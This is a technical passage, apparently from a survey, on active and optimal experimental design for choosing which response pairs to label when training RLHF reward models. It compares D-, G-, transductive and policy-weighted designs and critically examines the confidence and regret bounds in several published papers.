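A sequential D-optimal design works as follows.

1. Choose a first batch using V, as if θ were 0.
2. Fit θ̂ to all the labels so far, with a penalty on its size.
3. Use θ̂ to compute a win probability p̂ for every labelled pair and every candidate. Add up p̂(1 − p̂)zzᵀ over the labelled pairs, plus a small multiple of the identity, to get the information matrix Λ.
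4. Score each candidate by p̂(1 − p̂) zᵀΛ⁻¹z and buy a label for the one with the highest score.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget is spent.

The score in step 4 comes from the determinant formula given earlier for adding one pair at a time. To derive it, let w = p̂(1 − p̂) and v = Λ^(−1/2)z. Then

det(Λ + w zzᵀ) = det(Λ) · det(I + w vvᵀ) = det(Λ) · (1 + w zᵀΛ⁻¹z).

The last step holds because I + w vvᵀ stretches space by a factor of 1 + w|v|² along v and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. The pair with the highest score (the largest weighted prediction variance) therefore raises the determinant most, so the developers don't have to compute a new determinant for each candidate. The choice is *greedy*, meaning it is the best single addition to the existing labels but not necessarily part of the best set of n pairs.

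The penalty in step 2 affects which pairs the algorithm chooses as well as the fit. If θ̂ is far too long, the winner of every pair with a large feature difference appears certain, and the pair gets a score near zero. The algorithm would then avoid the pairs that could correct the mistake. With a strong penalty, θ̂ starts near zero and the early choices resemble those made with V.

Waiting for a label after every choice is slow, so developers usually buy labels in batches. They can still choose the pairs in a batch one at a time. For a fixed θ̂, the information in a label does not depend on which response wins, so they can add each chosen pair's information to Λ before its label arrives, then rescore the remaining pairs. Scoring all the pairs once and taking the top K is simpler, but those K pairs may be nearly identical.

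### Four published versions

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) propose APO in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*. For each prompt, APO finds the pair of responses whose logit is most uncertain, as measured by √(zᵀH⁻¹z), and then picks the prompt for which this value is largest. H contains the outcome variances of the pairs already labelled, plus a small multiple of the identity. The score leaves out the candidate's own p(1 − p), so APO differs from the greedy D-optimal step. It is closer to the G-criterion because it always targets the largest prediction variance. This fits their aim of bounding the loss in reward on the worst prompt. They prove that this loss shrinks like 1/√n and construct a case in which uniform sampling can fail. In experiments, they replace H with V, which needs less computation to update, and take the top pairs from one list for each batch.

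Liu and colleagues use the full score, p̂(1 − p̂) zᵀH⁻¹z. After each new estimate of θ, they recompute the outcome variances of all past pairs, so early errors in θ do not remain in H. They choose the annotator by the same criterion and prove that the most consistent annotator is not always the most informative, because consistency multiplies the logit and can push it past its most informative value. For batches, they too take the top K from one list.

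Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, adapt the rule to DPO. They treat the logarithm of the language model's response probability as linear in the last-layer features, apart from a normalising constant. A pair's logit is then

β(z·θ − b),

where b is the log-ratio of the two responses' probabilities under the original model and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from it. This is again a logistic regression, and the information in a label is β²p(1 − p)zzᵀ. Before training, the language model is identical to the original one, so all these logits are zero and the assumption θ = 0 from the previous approach holds for the model's own predictions, though not for the annotators. Kveton and colleagues select the pair with the largest weighted prediction variance, like Liu and colleagues, but they fix each pair's outcome variance at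 the time of selection and label no pair twice. A second version, ADPO+, takes its win probabilities from labels that someone has already collected. This suits developers who have more labels than they can afford to train on.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study control problems such as balancing a pole on a cart, where annotators compare two recorded runs. They choose pairs greedily to maximise the determinant of V, adding each pair to V before choosing the next. Their algorithm collects runs without asking for labels until labelling all of them would raise the determinant by a set factor. It then selects pairs only until the determinant reaches the value it would have if every collected pair were labelled once, which may take far fewer labels.

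They defend V partly because its inverse is easy to update after each pair, while H changes with every new θ̂. They also argue that H's tighter confidence sets don't improve the final guarantee, which contains the factor √κ either way. Here κ is one over the smallest possible outcome variance, about 57 if logits can reach 4 and about 22,000 if they can reach 10. The second argument is weak as a guide to practice, because a worst-case bound assumes every pair has that smallest variance and so doesn't reflect the benefit of choosing better pairs.

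The earlier pool of three pairs shows how the scores differ. The feature differences were (2, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and with θ = (2, 0) the outcome variances are about 0.018, 0.105 and 0.25. The table shows the long-run result of using each score if each pair stands for a large group of near-identical pairs and the developers already have the right θ.

| Score | Used by | Shares of pairs 1, 2 and 3 | Labels for the same ellipsoid volume | Largest prediction variance, with H |
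|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(1 − p) zᵀH⁻¹z | Liu and colleagues; Kveton and colleagues | 0%, 50%, 50% | 1 | 76 |
| zᵀH⁻¹z | Das and colleagues, in theory | 93%, 0%, 7% | 2.5 | 61 |
| zᵀV⁻¹z | Das and colleagues, in practice; Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | 50%, 0%, 50% | 1.2 | 113 |
| None (uniform sampling) | | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.2 | 68 |

APO's theoretical score achieves the smallest worst-case variance of the four, but it uses labels very inefficiently. It keeps selecting pair 1 because that pair's logit is the most uncertain, although a label on pair 2 gives more information about the same direction. The score based on V also prefers pair 1, since V ignores how predictable the pair's outcome is. In this pool, that score does slightly worse than uniform sampling on volume and much worse on the largest variance. If θ were near zero, the first three scores would all choose the same pairs, so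 how much the choice of score matters depends on how many pairs have a clear winner.

Zhao and Jun want only the sign of each logit, so their greedy rule scores a pair by the half-width of its confidence interval minus the size of its estimated logit. The score is positive only while the interval contains zero. In their example, d pairs each depend on a separate coordinate of θ, and one logit is a small number ε while the rest are 1. A rule based only on widths keeps all d intervals equally narrow and needs on the order of d/ε² labels to settle every sign, ignoring logarithms. Their rule concentrates on the pair with logit ε and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200.

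### Confidence bounds for adaptively chosen pairs

The standard analysis of a fixed design treats the list of pairs as given and the labels as independent random outcomes. This analysis does not directly apply to an adaptive design, which chooses pairs based on earlier labels, because the list of pairs then contains information about those labels.

For example, a developer comparing two equally good responses might collect one label, stop if the first response wins, and otherwise collect a second label. The first response's share of wins is then 1 with probability 1/2, 1/2 with probability 1/4 and 0 with probability 1/4, which averages 62.5% instead of 50%. If the list contains only one label, that label must be a win. Selection by information score is subtler, but it also lets earlier outcomes determine which pairs appear later, so a confidence interval derived for a fixed list no longer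 has its stated coverage.

Zhao and Jun avoid the problem by collecting fresh labels. In each round of their main algorithm, they fix the pairs before collecting that round's labels, then fit θ̂ only to those labels. At the end, they collect new labels for all the pairs chosen in these rounds and compute the final estimate from the new labels alone. Given the chosen pairs, the new labels are independent, so the fixed-design bound applies. This requires roughly twice as many labels.

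The other main remedy is a bound that permits adaptive choices. The developer chooses each pair before seeing its label, so the surprise y − p still averages zero given everything that happened earlier. The weighted sum of the surprises is then a *martingale*, a process with no predictable drift, and *self-normalised* bounds limit its size relative to the information matrix that the chosen pairs produce. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove a bound of this kind that holds at every point in the labelling process at once. With high probability,

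(θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂) ≤ a constant times κ[log(1/δ) + d log(t/d)] + λ,

where V is here the sum of zzᵀ over the labelled pairs plus λ times the identity, t counts the labels and δ is the permitted probability of failure. Das and colleagues have a similar bound with H, and so do Kveton and colleagues. Zhao and Jun remark that a well-known 2011 bound by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári also requires non-adaptive data, but this is a mistake, because that bound was designed for adaptive choices.

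This generality makes the interval wider. Kveton and colleagues bound the largest logit error by a quantity of order d/√n, and they note that a different analysis, with a separate bound for each of the N pairs, would give about √(d log N / n). The difference is large when there are hundreds of features. Their bound also assumes that the pool stays diverse enough as they use up its pairs, and they have not derived how large the constant in that assumption can be.

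The fixed-design bound also needs many labels before it applies. The version that Zhao and Jun use holds only if no labelled pair has too large a prediction variance, and their constants imply that this requires at least 459d² labels for d features, or about 46,000 for ten features. Neither type of bound is very informative for a reward model with a thousand features and a few thousand labels.

Liu and colleagues instead prove a large-sample result. As the number of labels grows, θ̂ approaches θ and the selection converges to the D-optimal design for the true θ. The error of θ̂ becomes Gaussian, with the same covariance matrix as if that design had been used from the start, so not knowing θ makes no difference in the limit. But the proof keeps the pool fixed while the number of labels grows without bound, which requires labelling the same pairs repeatedly, and most preference datasets have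 one label per pair.

In a Bayesian analysis, credible regions for θ have the same formula for adaptive and fixed designs, because the selection rule uses only labels already in the data and therefore cancels from the posterior distribution. These regions are only as reliable as the prior and the Bradley–Terry model used to compute them.

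## Worst-case guarantees from G-optimal designs

Developers who fix the list of pairs before buying any labels avoid the dependence between pairs and labels that complicates adaptive methods. They compute a G-optimal design from V and buy labels in proportion to its weights. By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, every pair in the pool then has a prediction variance of at most d, however large the pool is. This bounds the errors of all estimated logits simultaneously.

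### Splitting the error in two

Let S be the sum of zzᵀ over the n labels. If the weights translate into whole numbers of labels, S = nV(π). The error in the estimated logit of a pair is z·(θ̂ − θ), which is also the dot product of S^(−1/2)z and S^(1/2)(θ̂ − θ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

|z·(θ̂ − θ)| ≤ √(zᵀS⁻¹z) · √((θ̂ − θ)ᵀS(θ̂ − θ)).

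The first factor, the *design term*, is the square root of the pair's prediction variance divided by n. Under a G-optimal design, it is at most √(d/n) for every pair. Uniform sampling has no such limit, because a rare pair may be the only one that covers some direction.

The second factor, the *parameter term*, is the same for every pair. It measures the error of θ̂ on a scale where all d directions contribute squared errors of similar size, so its square grows like d. To prove this, Mukherjee and colleagues cover the unit sphere with at most 6^d points, so that every direction is within distance 1/2 of some point. They apply a standard error bound at each point and allow each bound to fail with probability δ/6^d. The resulting bound contains log(6^d/δ) = d log 6 + log(1/δ). For numerical scores with noise of variance 1, the squared parameter term is at most 16d + 8 log(1/δ).

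Multiplying √d by √(d/n) gives an error of order d/√n, or a squared error of order d²/n.

### When a finite pool gives a better bound

Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality only if z is proportional to S(θ̂ − θ), and most pools contain no pair in that exact direction. For one pair chosen in advance, the squared error is of order d/n, which is smaller than the Cauchy–Schwarz bound by a factor of d. The bound has this extra factor because its parameter term covers every possible direction, including directions that no pair in the pool has.

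A *union bound* covers only the N pairs being compared. The probability that at least one of N bounds fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, so we can let each bound fail with probability δ/N. A Gaussian error exceeds √(2 log(2N/δ)) standard deviations with at most that probability. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every squared error is at most 2 log(2N/δ) times its variance, which is of order (d/n) log(N/δ). Mukherjee and colleagues mention this improvement for scores but state their theorems with d²/n.

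The table compares the bounds when all pairs are near-ties, so each logit's error variance is at most 4d/n. It lists the number of labels needed to keep errors below 0.5 with 95% confidence, using the large-sample Gaussian approximation.

| Features | One pair chosen in advance | All pairs in a pool of 100,000 (union bound) | All directions (Cauchy–Schwarz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 610 | 4,900 | 2,900 |
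| 100 | 6,100 | 49,000 | 199,000 |
| 1,000 | 61,000 | 486,000 | 17 million |

For a pool of this size, the union bound is better with 20 or more features. A pool a hundred times larger would raise the values in the middle column by only about 30%. The advantage disappears when the number of pairs grows exponentially with d, because log N is then of order d.

These figures treat the error as exactly Gaussian. Jun, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits*, prove a bound for logistic regression with a finite number of labels. Let S_H be the sum of p(1 − p)zzᵀ over the labels and m the number of distinct pairs among them. For a fixed list of labelled pairs and any one pair z, with probability at least 1 − δ,

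|z·(θ̂ − θ)| ≤ 3.5 √(zᵀS_H⁻¹z) · √log(2(2 + m)/δ).

The proof is difficult because the curvature of the log-likelihood changes between θ and θ̂, so the error is not a simple weighted sum of the residuals y − p. Jun and colleagues separate out such a sum and bound the remainder by a multiple of D, the largest logit error among the labelled pairs. They then apply the resulting error bound to the labelled pairs, which gives an inequality of the form D ≤ a + bD. This bounds D if b < 1.

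That requires every labelled pair to have a prediction variance under S_H of at most 1/(d + log(6(2 + m)/δ)), which takes at least 4d² labels. Zhao and Jun restate the bound with 2.4 in place of 3.5 but multiply d in this condition by about 115, which raises the minimum to the 459d² labels given earlier.

Replacing δ with δ/N extends the bound to the whole pool. For 100 features, 100,000 pairs and 5,050 distinct labelled pairs, the bound with its original constants requires about 465,000 labels to reach the accuracy in the table. That is almost ten times the Gaussian figure for the union bound, and more than the Gaussian figure for all directions. At this size, the constants in the proof cancel the improvement from d² to d.

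### Where the curvature enters

The design matrix V ignores the outcome variances, so the analysis has to account for them later. As before, let κ be one over the smallest p(1 − p) in the range of logits that the analysis allows. The simplest argument writes the error, leaving aside any penalty on θ, as

θ̂ − θ = G⁻¹ Σ (y − p)z,

where G is the sum of zzᵀ with each term weighted by a curvature between θ and θ̂. No weight is below 1/κ, so G is at least S/κ, and the parameter term grows by up to a factor of κ.

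This is too pessimistic, because a predictable label has little noise as well as little information. The variance of y − p is p(1 − p). If S_H replaces S in both factors, the parameter term stays of order √d and the squared design term is at most κd/n, so the error grows by √κ instead of κ. With logits up to 4, that is a factor of 7.5 instead of 57.

The bound by Jun and colleagues has this sharper form. Their condition on the labelled pairs still depends on the smallest outcome variance, because pairs with nearly certain outcomes raise the prediction variances under S_H. They also prove that some dependence on κ is unavoidable. For one family of problems, any method that reliably finds the best item needs a number of labels that includes a term proportional to κ.

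### Rankings of several responses

Annotators often see more than two responses to a prompt. Mukherjee and colleagues consider a pool of lists, each with K responses. The annotator either gives every response in a list a noisy numerical score or ranks all K.

A matrix Aᵢ describes list i. Its columns are the features of the K responses for scores, and the K(K − 1)/2 feature differences for rankings. The design puts weights on whole lists because the developers cannot ask for only the most informative part of a ranking. The design matrix becomes V(π) = Σ πᵢAᵢAᵢᵀ, and the prediction variance becomes the trace of AᵢᵀV⁻¹Aᵢ, which is the sum of the prediction variances of the list's columns. In the matrix version of the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, the same three conditions are equivalent, with this trace replacing a single pair's prediction variance. The same proof works because the weighted average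 of the traces is still d for every design. The largest trace under an optimal design is therefore d, and an optimal design needs at most d(d + 1)/2 lists.

Their algorithm, Dope, computes this design, collects n answers and fits θ once. For the sum of squared errors in the worst list, they prove bounds of order

(d² + d log(1/δ))/n for scores and K⁶(d² + d log(1/δ))/n for rankings.

Of the K⁶ in the bound, K⁴ comes from an error bound by Zhu and colleagues and K² from counting the pairs in a list. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be loose in K, and a direct calculation confirms that it is. If the responses in every list are equally good, one ranking of seven responses contains as much information about θ as 8.8 labels spread evenly over the 21 pairs. Going from two responses to seven raises the expected sum of squared errors in a list by a factor of 2.4, even though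 the sum has 21 terms instead of one, while the bound rises by a factor of more than 1,800. The K⁶ is therefore not a reason to avoid longer rankings.

The constant in the final bound accounts for curvature. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that all feature vectors and θ have length at most 1, so no logit exceeds 2. With two responses, the smallest possible outcome variance is then 0.105, but their proof uses a lower limit of e⁻⁴/4, or about 0.0046. The bound contains the inverse square of this limit, which is a factor of about 48,000. Using the true minimum would reduce that factor to 91.

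They also bound the *ranking loss*, the number of response pairs that the fitted reward puts in the wrong order. Let Δ be the true difference in reward between two responses. The expected loss is at most the sum, over all response pairs in all lists, of

2 exp(−Δ²n/(8d)) for scores and exp(−Δ²n/(CK⁴d) + d) for rankings,

with an unspecified constant C. The first expression uses an error bound for each response separately. The second uses Cauchy–Schwarz, which adds d to the exponent, so it gives no useful limit until Δ²n exceeds CK⁴d². For 100 features and a reward difference of 0.5, limiting the chance of a wrong order to 1% takes about 17,000 answers in the first case. In the second it takes about 670,000 labels on pairs even if C is 1.

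Zhao and Jun describe the existing guarantees for G- and D-optimal designs as purely worst-case. This is true of the prediction-error bounds, but the ranking-loss bound depends on each pair's own Δ. The design itself ignores these differences, so their criticism still applies to it. Mukherjee and colleagues believe Dope is close to optimal but do not prove a lower bound.

### Simple regret

A developer may care less about individual logits than about whether the fitted reward picks good responses. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) measures this by *simple regret*, the largest loss over all prompts. The loss on a prompt is the true reward of the best available response minus the true reward of the response with the highest fitted reward. The rewards of responses compared during labeling do not count, since nobody is harmed when an annotator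 compares two bad responses.

Let a be the features of the best response and â those of the chosen one. The chosen response has the higher fitted reward, so θ̂·(a − â) is zero or negative, and therefore

θ·(a − â) ≤ (θ − θ̂)·(a − â).

The regret is thus at most the logit error of one particular pair. We don't know in advance which pair that will be, but a bound that holds for every pair covers it. *Learning What to Recommend* (Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for items judged one at a time, where the regret is at most twice the largest prediction error.

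The algorithm by Scheid and colleagues, ODPO, works offline:

1. Generate K responses to each prompt and compute the feature differences of all pairs with the same prompt.
2. Compute an approximately optimal design for V with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm.
3. Multiply each weight by n, round up, and buy that many labels for the pair.
4. Fit θ once with a penalty on its size, and project the estimate onto the unit ball.
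5. For each prompt, choose the response with the highest fitted reward.

An exact optimal design with 100 features needs at most 5,050 distinct pairs, so 100,000 labels would mean about 20 or more per pair on average. The theory treats repeated labels of the same pair as independent draws. Rounding each pair's label count up to a whole number could add as many as 5,050 labels to the budget.

Scheid and colleagues also assume that the features and θ lie in the unit ball. Their bound on the expected regret is

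30 (d + 2)/√n · √log((4n + 1)/d^(1−1/d)) + 31/√n.

The 30 is the product of 10 for the curvature, 2 for the projection and 1.5 for the approximate design. The curvature factor is only 10 because no logit can exceed 2, so no response beats another more than 88% of the time. Many real pairs have a clearer winner. If logits could reach 4, the same argument would give a curvature factor of 57.

### Responses that arrive one prompt at a time

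ODPO requires the whole pool before the developers buy any labels. Scheid and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a regret that shrinks to zero if it receives one prompt at a time and has to choose a pair from that prompt's responses before receiving the next.

The proof needs only two features. The two responses differ only in the first feature for the first n − 1 prompts, and only in the second for the last prompt. The true θ has a weight of 0 on the first feature and either 1 or −1 on the second, so the first n − 1 labels are fair coin flips. Only the last label gives any information about θ, and it is wrong 12% of the time. Following it leads to a loss of 2 when it is wrong, or about 0.24 on average, and no method has a smaller worst-case average loss.

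If the same prompts were all available in a pool, the developers could put half of the labels on the last pair. The result is therefore a reason to generate all responses before labelling. It depends on an adversary who withholds the crucial direction until the end, so it does not apply if prompts arrive in random order and each important direction appears regularly.

### A lower bound, and the size of the constants

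Scheid and colleagues also prove a lower bound for known pools. Their difficult case has 2^d responses, one for every way of setting each of d features to 1/√d or −1/√d. Each coordinate of θ is √(d/n) or −√(d/n), and the best response has the same signs as θ.

Suppose one sign of θ changes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data can tell two hypotheses apart, is then at most 5 for all n labels together, whichever pairs the algorithm chooses. An inequality due to Bretagnolle and Huber implies that the probabilities of getting this sign wrong under the two hypotheses add up to at least e⁻⁵/2. Averaging over all sign patterns shows that, for some θ, the expected number of wrong signs is at least de⁻⁵/4. Each wrong sign costs at least 1/√n in reward, so the expected regret is at least

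d e⁻⁵/(4√n).

The theorem assumes at least 16 features and d² labels, although the step that yields the 5 needs about 4.3d² labels.

Scheid and colleagues describe their upper and lower bounds on regret as matching up to constant and logarithmic factors. With 100 features and 100,000 labels, the upper bound is about 28 and the lower bound is about 0.0005, a ratio of roughly 53,000. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so regret cannot exceed 2, and even choosing responses at random satisfies the upper bound. With 100 features, the upper bound drops below 2 only at about 33 million labels.

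Both constants can be improved. If the coordinates of θ in the lower-bound proof are smaller by a factor of √10, the same argument gives 0.015, about 28 times the original lower bound. For the upper bound, the Gaussian approximation with a union bound over 100,000 pairs limits the largest logit error to 0.35 if all pairs are near-ties, and to 0.54 if every outcome variance has the smallest value the assumptions allow. The regret is then no larger than these values with 95% confidence, which is informative, unlike an upper bound of 28.

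The matching rates show that, in the worst case and ignoring logarithms, twice as many features require four times as many labels for the same regret, and so does halving the regret. Adaptive selection cannot improve this rate, because the limit on the information in the labels holds for any choice of pairs. The result also partly fills the gap left by Mukherjee and colleagues. Regret is at most the largest logit error, so no method can guarantee that the squared error for pairs shrinks faster than d²/n on every pool.

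The difficult case behind the lower bound has exponentially many responses, about 10³⁰ for 100 features. For a pool of N = 100,000 pairs, the union bound gives the better rate of √(d log N/n), so the lower bound does not apply to such a pool. Matching rates also do not show that the optimal design beats uniform sampling. In the difficult case, random pairs differ in half of the features on average, and uniform sampling needs at most twice as many labels as the optimal design to achieve the same largest prediction variance. Uniform sampling therefore has the same rate, d/√n, and the comparison of rates already ignores a factor of 53,000, so it cannot show a difference of a factor of two.

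### Easier problems than the worst case

Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues study single items with yes-or-no outcomes and measure regret as a loss in the probability of success. They prove matching rates of order d/√(κ*n), up to logarithms and terms that shrink faster with n, where κ* is one over the outcome variance of the best item. A larger κ* reduces this regret, unlike κ above, because the regret is measured in probability rather than logits. In their difficult case, where all outcomes are nearly certain, the loss in logits is of order d√(κ*/n), and the loss in probability is only about 1/κ* times as large. The loss in logits is the relevant one for developers who train a language model on the reward itself.

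Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues also simulated how much easier a problem becomes when the worst-case structure is absent. Using an eight-dimensional parameter, they first gave their algorithms 128 good items, all with logits near 4. The algorithms needed several thousand labels to reduce the regret to 0.01. The researchers then added 14 poor items with logits near zero, whose outcomes are much less predictable. Most runs needed only a few hundred labels, because the algorithms used many of their labels on the poor items. Uniform sampling also improved, but the gain was smaller and less consistent. In preference data, the counterpart of a poor item is a pair of mediocre responses with very different features and an uncertain winner.

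## Guarantees for designs aimed at a chosen target

A G-optimal design limits the error on every pair in the pool equally, which developers seldom need. In the simulation by Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues, the poor items were worth labelling because they gave information about θ, but nobody needed to know exactly how poor they were. A design can do better if developers decide in advance which errors matter. They may care about a particular set of pairs, about which response wins in each pair, or about the language model they will train on the reward.

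### Labelling one set of pairs to predict another

A *transductive design* separates the pairs that annotators label from the *target* pairs, whose logits the developers want to know. The two sets need not overlap. A company that cannot show its customers' prompts to annotators could label public prompts instead. Fiez, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits*, give an example from drug discovery, where a laboratory can predict the effect of safe doses by testing doses that would be unsafe for patients.

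The objective differs from the G-criterion in one place. The weights π still lie on the pairs available for labelling, but the maximum runs over the target pairs y:

minimise over π the largest yᵀV(π)⁻¹y among the targets.

*Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (Soare, Lazaric and Munos, 2014) used this criterion to find the best of several items. The targets were the differences between items, but the measurements were noisy scores of single items.

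The best pairs to label may lie outside the target set. Suppose annotators can label three pairs, with feature differences (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, −0.1), and only the third is a target.

| Where the labels go | Prediction variance of the target, with V | Labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| All to the target pair | 1 | 6.25 |
| Half to each of the other pairs (G-optimal) | 0.2 | 1.25 |
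| Three quarters to (1, 0), one quarter to (0, 1) | 0.16 | 1 |

The two responses in the target pair are similar, so a label on it measures a small difference with a lot of noise. Labels on the other two pairs measure the same two weights with larger differences. The variance can also be found geometrically. The pool's feature differences and their negatives form the corners of a shape, and the target vector can be stretched by a factor of c until it reaches the shape's edge. Fiez and colleagues show that a design then exists with a variance of 1/c². Here c is 2.5, so the variance is 0.16.

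This saving relies on the linear model. If a small difference in accuracy matters less than proportionally, estimating the target from labels on the first two pairs will give the wrong answer, and only labels on the target itself would reveal the error.

A benchmark by Soare and colleagues is more extreme. Its two-dimensional version has items with features (1, 0), (cos 0.01, sin 0.01) and (0, 1), and θ is (2, 0). The first item is better than the second by only 0.0001, and the third has value 0. Scoring the first two items equally often gives their difference a prediction variance of 4. Putting almost all the measurements on the third item reduces this variance by a factor of about 40,000, to about 0.0001, because the first two items differ almost entirely in the second feature.

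### Discarding responses in rounds

Usually the developers don't know which differences matter, because that depends on θ. To identify the best item, they have to estimate its lead over each rival precisely enough to see that the lead is positive. A lead half as large needs four times as many measurements. Fiez and colleagues therefore measure the difficulty of a problem by

ψ* = minimum over π of the largest yᵀV(π)⁻¹y / (y·θ)²,

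where y runs over the feature differences between the best item and each of the others. They prove that any method that finds the best item with probability 1 − δ, whatever θ is, needs at least ψ* log(1/(2.4δ)) measurements on average when the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. In the two-dimensional benchmark, ψ* is about 10,000, so 95% confidence takes at least 21,000 measurements.

Someone who knew θ could get within a logarithmic factor of this limit with a fixed design. Without that knowledge, a fixed design may need about d times as many measurements. The algorithm by Fiez and colleagues, RAGE, avoids most of this loss by working in rounds:

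1. Compute the transductive design whose targets are all differences between the items still in contention.
2. Take enough measurements to estimate every one of these differences to within a set tolerance, with high probability.
3. Fit θ to this round's measurements alone.
4. Discard every item that trails another by more than the tolerance, halve the tolerance, and repeat until one item remains.

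RAGE discards the best item only if a confidence bound fails, because otherwise no other item's estimated reward can exceed the best item's by more than the tolerance. It may still measure discarded items, since they can be informative about the remaining ones. It fixes each round's design before that round begins, so the narrower confidence intervals for fixed designs apply. In simulations with two to ten features, Soare and colleagues found that a similar algorithm needed hardly more measurements as features were added, while the fixed designs needed many more. A version that updated after every measurement lost this advantage, because its intervals had to be wider by a factor of about √d.

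RAGE's total number of measurements is at most ψ* times logarithmic factors, plus a minimum number in each round that is required for rounding the weights to whole numbers. With the rounding method and default tolerance that Fiez and colleagues describe, this minimum is about 25,000 measurements for 100 features.

Fiez and colleagues overstate one result. For a version of the benchmark where θ has length 1 and a small angle α separates the two good items, they conclude that the number of samples RAGE needs barely depends on α. They take the best item's lead to be about α, but it is 1 − cos α, or about α²/2, so the number of samples grows like 4/α². A fixed design needs about d times as many, so adapting still has an advantage.

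These results apply to numerical scores with constant noise. Jun and colleagues used their confidence bound for logistic regression to prove similar guarantees for yes-or-no outcomes, and Zhao and Jun built on this work.

### Getting every preference right

Zhao and Jun want the fitted reward to pick the better response in every pair of the pool. With n labels, the error in a pair's logit is at most a constant times √(zᵀH⁻¹z/n), ignoring logarithms. The fitted logit has the right sign if this error is smaller than |z·θ|, which requires n to exceed a constant times

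zᵀH⁻¹z / (z·θ)².

The pair with the largest ratio determines how many labels the developers need, so the ideal design minimises this largest ratio, and ρ* denotes the minimum. The ratio's denominator is the squared difference in reward between the two responses, which the G-criterion leaves out. The formula for ρ* resembles the one for ψ*, but here every pair in the pool is a target, including pairs of two bad responses.

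Since θ is unknown, the algorithm first collects warm-up labels using a G-optimal design for V. It then works in rounds, like RAGE. A pair remains active until its estimated logit exceeds the current tolerance. Each round's design targets the active pairs but may select any pair in the pool for labeling. It also keeps every pair's prediction variance low enough for the confidence bound to apply.

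Zhao and Jun's theorem bounds the total number of labels by a constant times ρ* + κd², again ignoring logarithms, where κ is one over the smallest outcome variance. Only ρ* depends on how close the individual pairs are, and it can exceed κd² only if some logit is below roughly 1/√d.

The constants in the warm-up formula are so large that, for ten features, a pool of 1,000 pairs and 95% confidence, it requires at least 2.4 million labels, even if all the pairs are near-ties and κ has its lowest value of 4. The developers would also need to know κ in advance. In their simulations, Zhao and Jun use a practical version with only 5d warm-up labels, which the theorem does not cover.

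Their lower bound shows that no method can avoid a cost related to ρ*. Take the pair with the largest ratio and find a nearby θ′ that reverses its preference. A reliable method must collect enough labels to distinguish θ from θ′. If a pair's logit changes by a between θ and θ′, one label on it contributes a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most a²/8. Adding up these contributions gives a minimum of

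(8/κ) ρ* log(1/(2.4δ))

labels on average. The ρ* term in the upper bound therefore exceeds the lower bound by a factor of κ/8, apart from constants and logarithms. This factor is 1.2 if logits reach 2, 7 if they reach 4 and about 2,800 if they reach 10. Some of it may come from the proof, which uses the largest possible outcome variance, 1/4, for every pair. If reversing the hardest pair changes all the other logits only slightly, the same argument gives about 2ρ* log(1/(2.4δ)), whatever κ is. The comparison leaves out the κd² term, so the theorem shows near-optimality only for problems where ρ* is much larger.

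### The greedy rule

Zhao and Jun's greedy rule scores each pair by the half-width of its interval minus the absolute value of its estimated logit. It needs no warm-up and no optimisation over weights. Early on, the intervals are wide and the rule behaves much like the G-criterion. As the intervals shrink, the estimated logit matters more and the rule concentrates on near-ties.

In their example of d unrelated pairs, where one logit is ε and the others are 1, the greedy rule reduces the number of labels needed from order d/ε² to order d + 1/ε². The exact numbers also depend on the outcome variances, because settling the sign of a logit g takes a number of labels proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)g²). With ε = 0.1 and the constant factor left out, that is about 5 labels for each ordinary pair and 401 for the near-tie. For d = 100, the greedy rule therefore needs 99 × 5 + 401, or about 900 labels,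 while APO needs about 50,800. Uniform sampling, which Zhao and Jun leave out of this comparison, needs about 40,100. Uniform sampling does better than APO here because APO gives extra labels to the pairs with predictable outcomes.

No pair in this example gives information about any other, which favours a rule that always labels the unresolved pair itself. The earlier three-pair pool is less favourable if θ is (0.5, 1.4), because the pair (0.3, −0.1) then has a logit of 0.01 while the other two have clear winners. After settling those two, the rule labels only the near-tie. A design that minimises Zhao and Jun's own ratio would mostly label the other two pairs and need only about a fifth as many labels. Zhao and Jun use the greedy rule in their experiments on human preference data but prove no general guarantee for it.

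### Weighting errors by their effect on the trained model

The standard training objective is the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original language model. If developers train on an estimate θ̂ instead of the true θ, the loss on this objective is exactly

β × average over prompts of KL(model trained on θ̂ ‖ model trained on θ),

as Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, set out. For a small error h = θ̂ − θ, this is approximately ½hᵀGh, where

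G = (1/β) × average over prompts of the covariance of the response features.

The covariance is taken over the responses of the model trained on θ. The error h has a covariance of about H⁻¹/n, so the expected loss is approximately

trace(GH⁻¹) / (2n).

A *policy-weighted* design minimises this trace. Replacing G with the identity matrix would give the A-criterion, which depends on the units of the features. Using G removes this dependence, because rescaling a feature changes G and H together.

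Up to a constant, the trace is the average prediction variance over pairs of responses from the trained model. A covariance matrix is half the average of zzᵀ, where z is the difference between two independent draws, so the expected loss equals this average variance divided by 4βn. The policy-weighted criterion is therefore transductive. Its targets are the pairs that the trained model would generate, and it minimises their average variance instead of the largest. If the model's responses to the same prompt never differ in some feature, an error in that feature's weight does not increase the loss.

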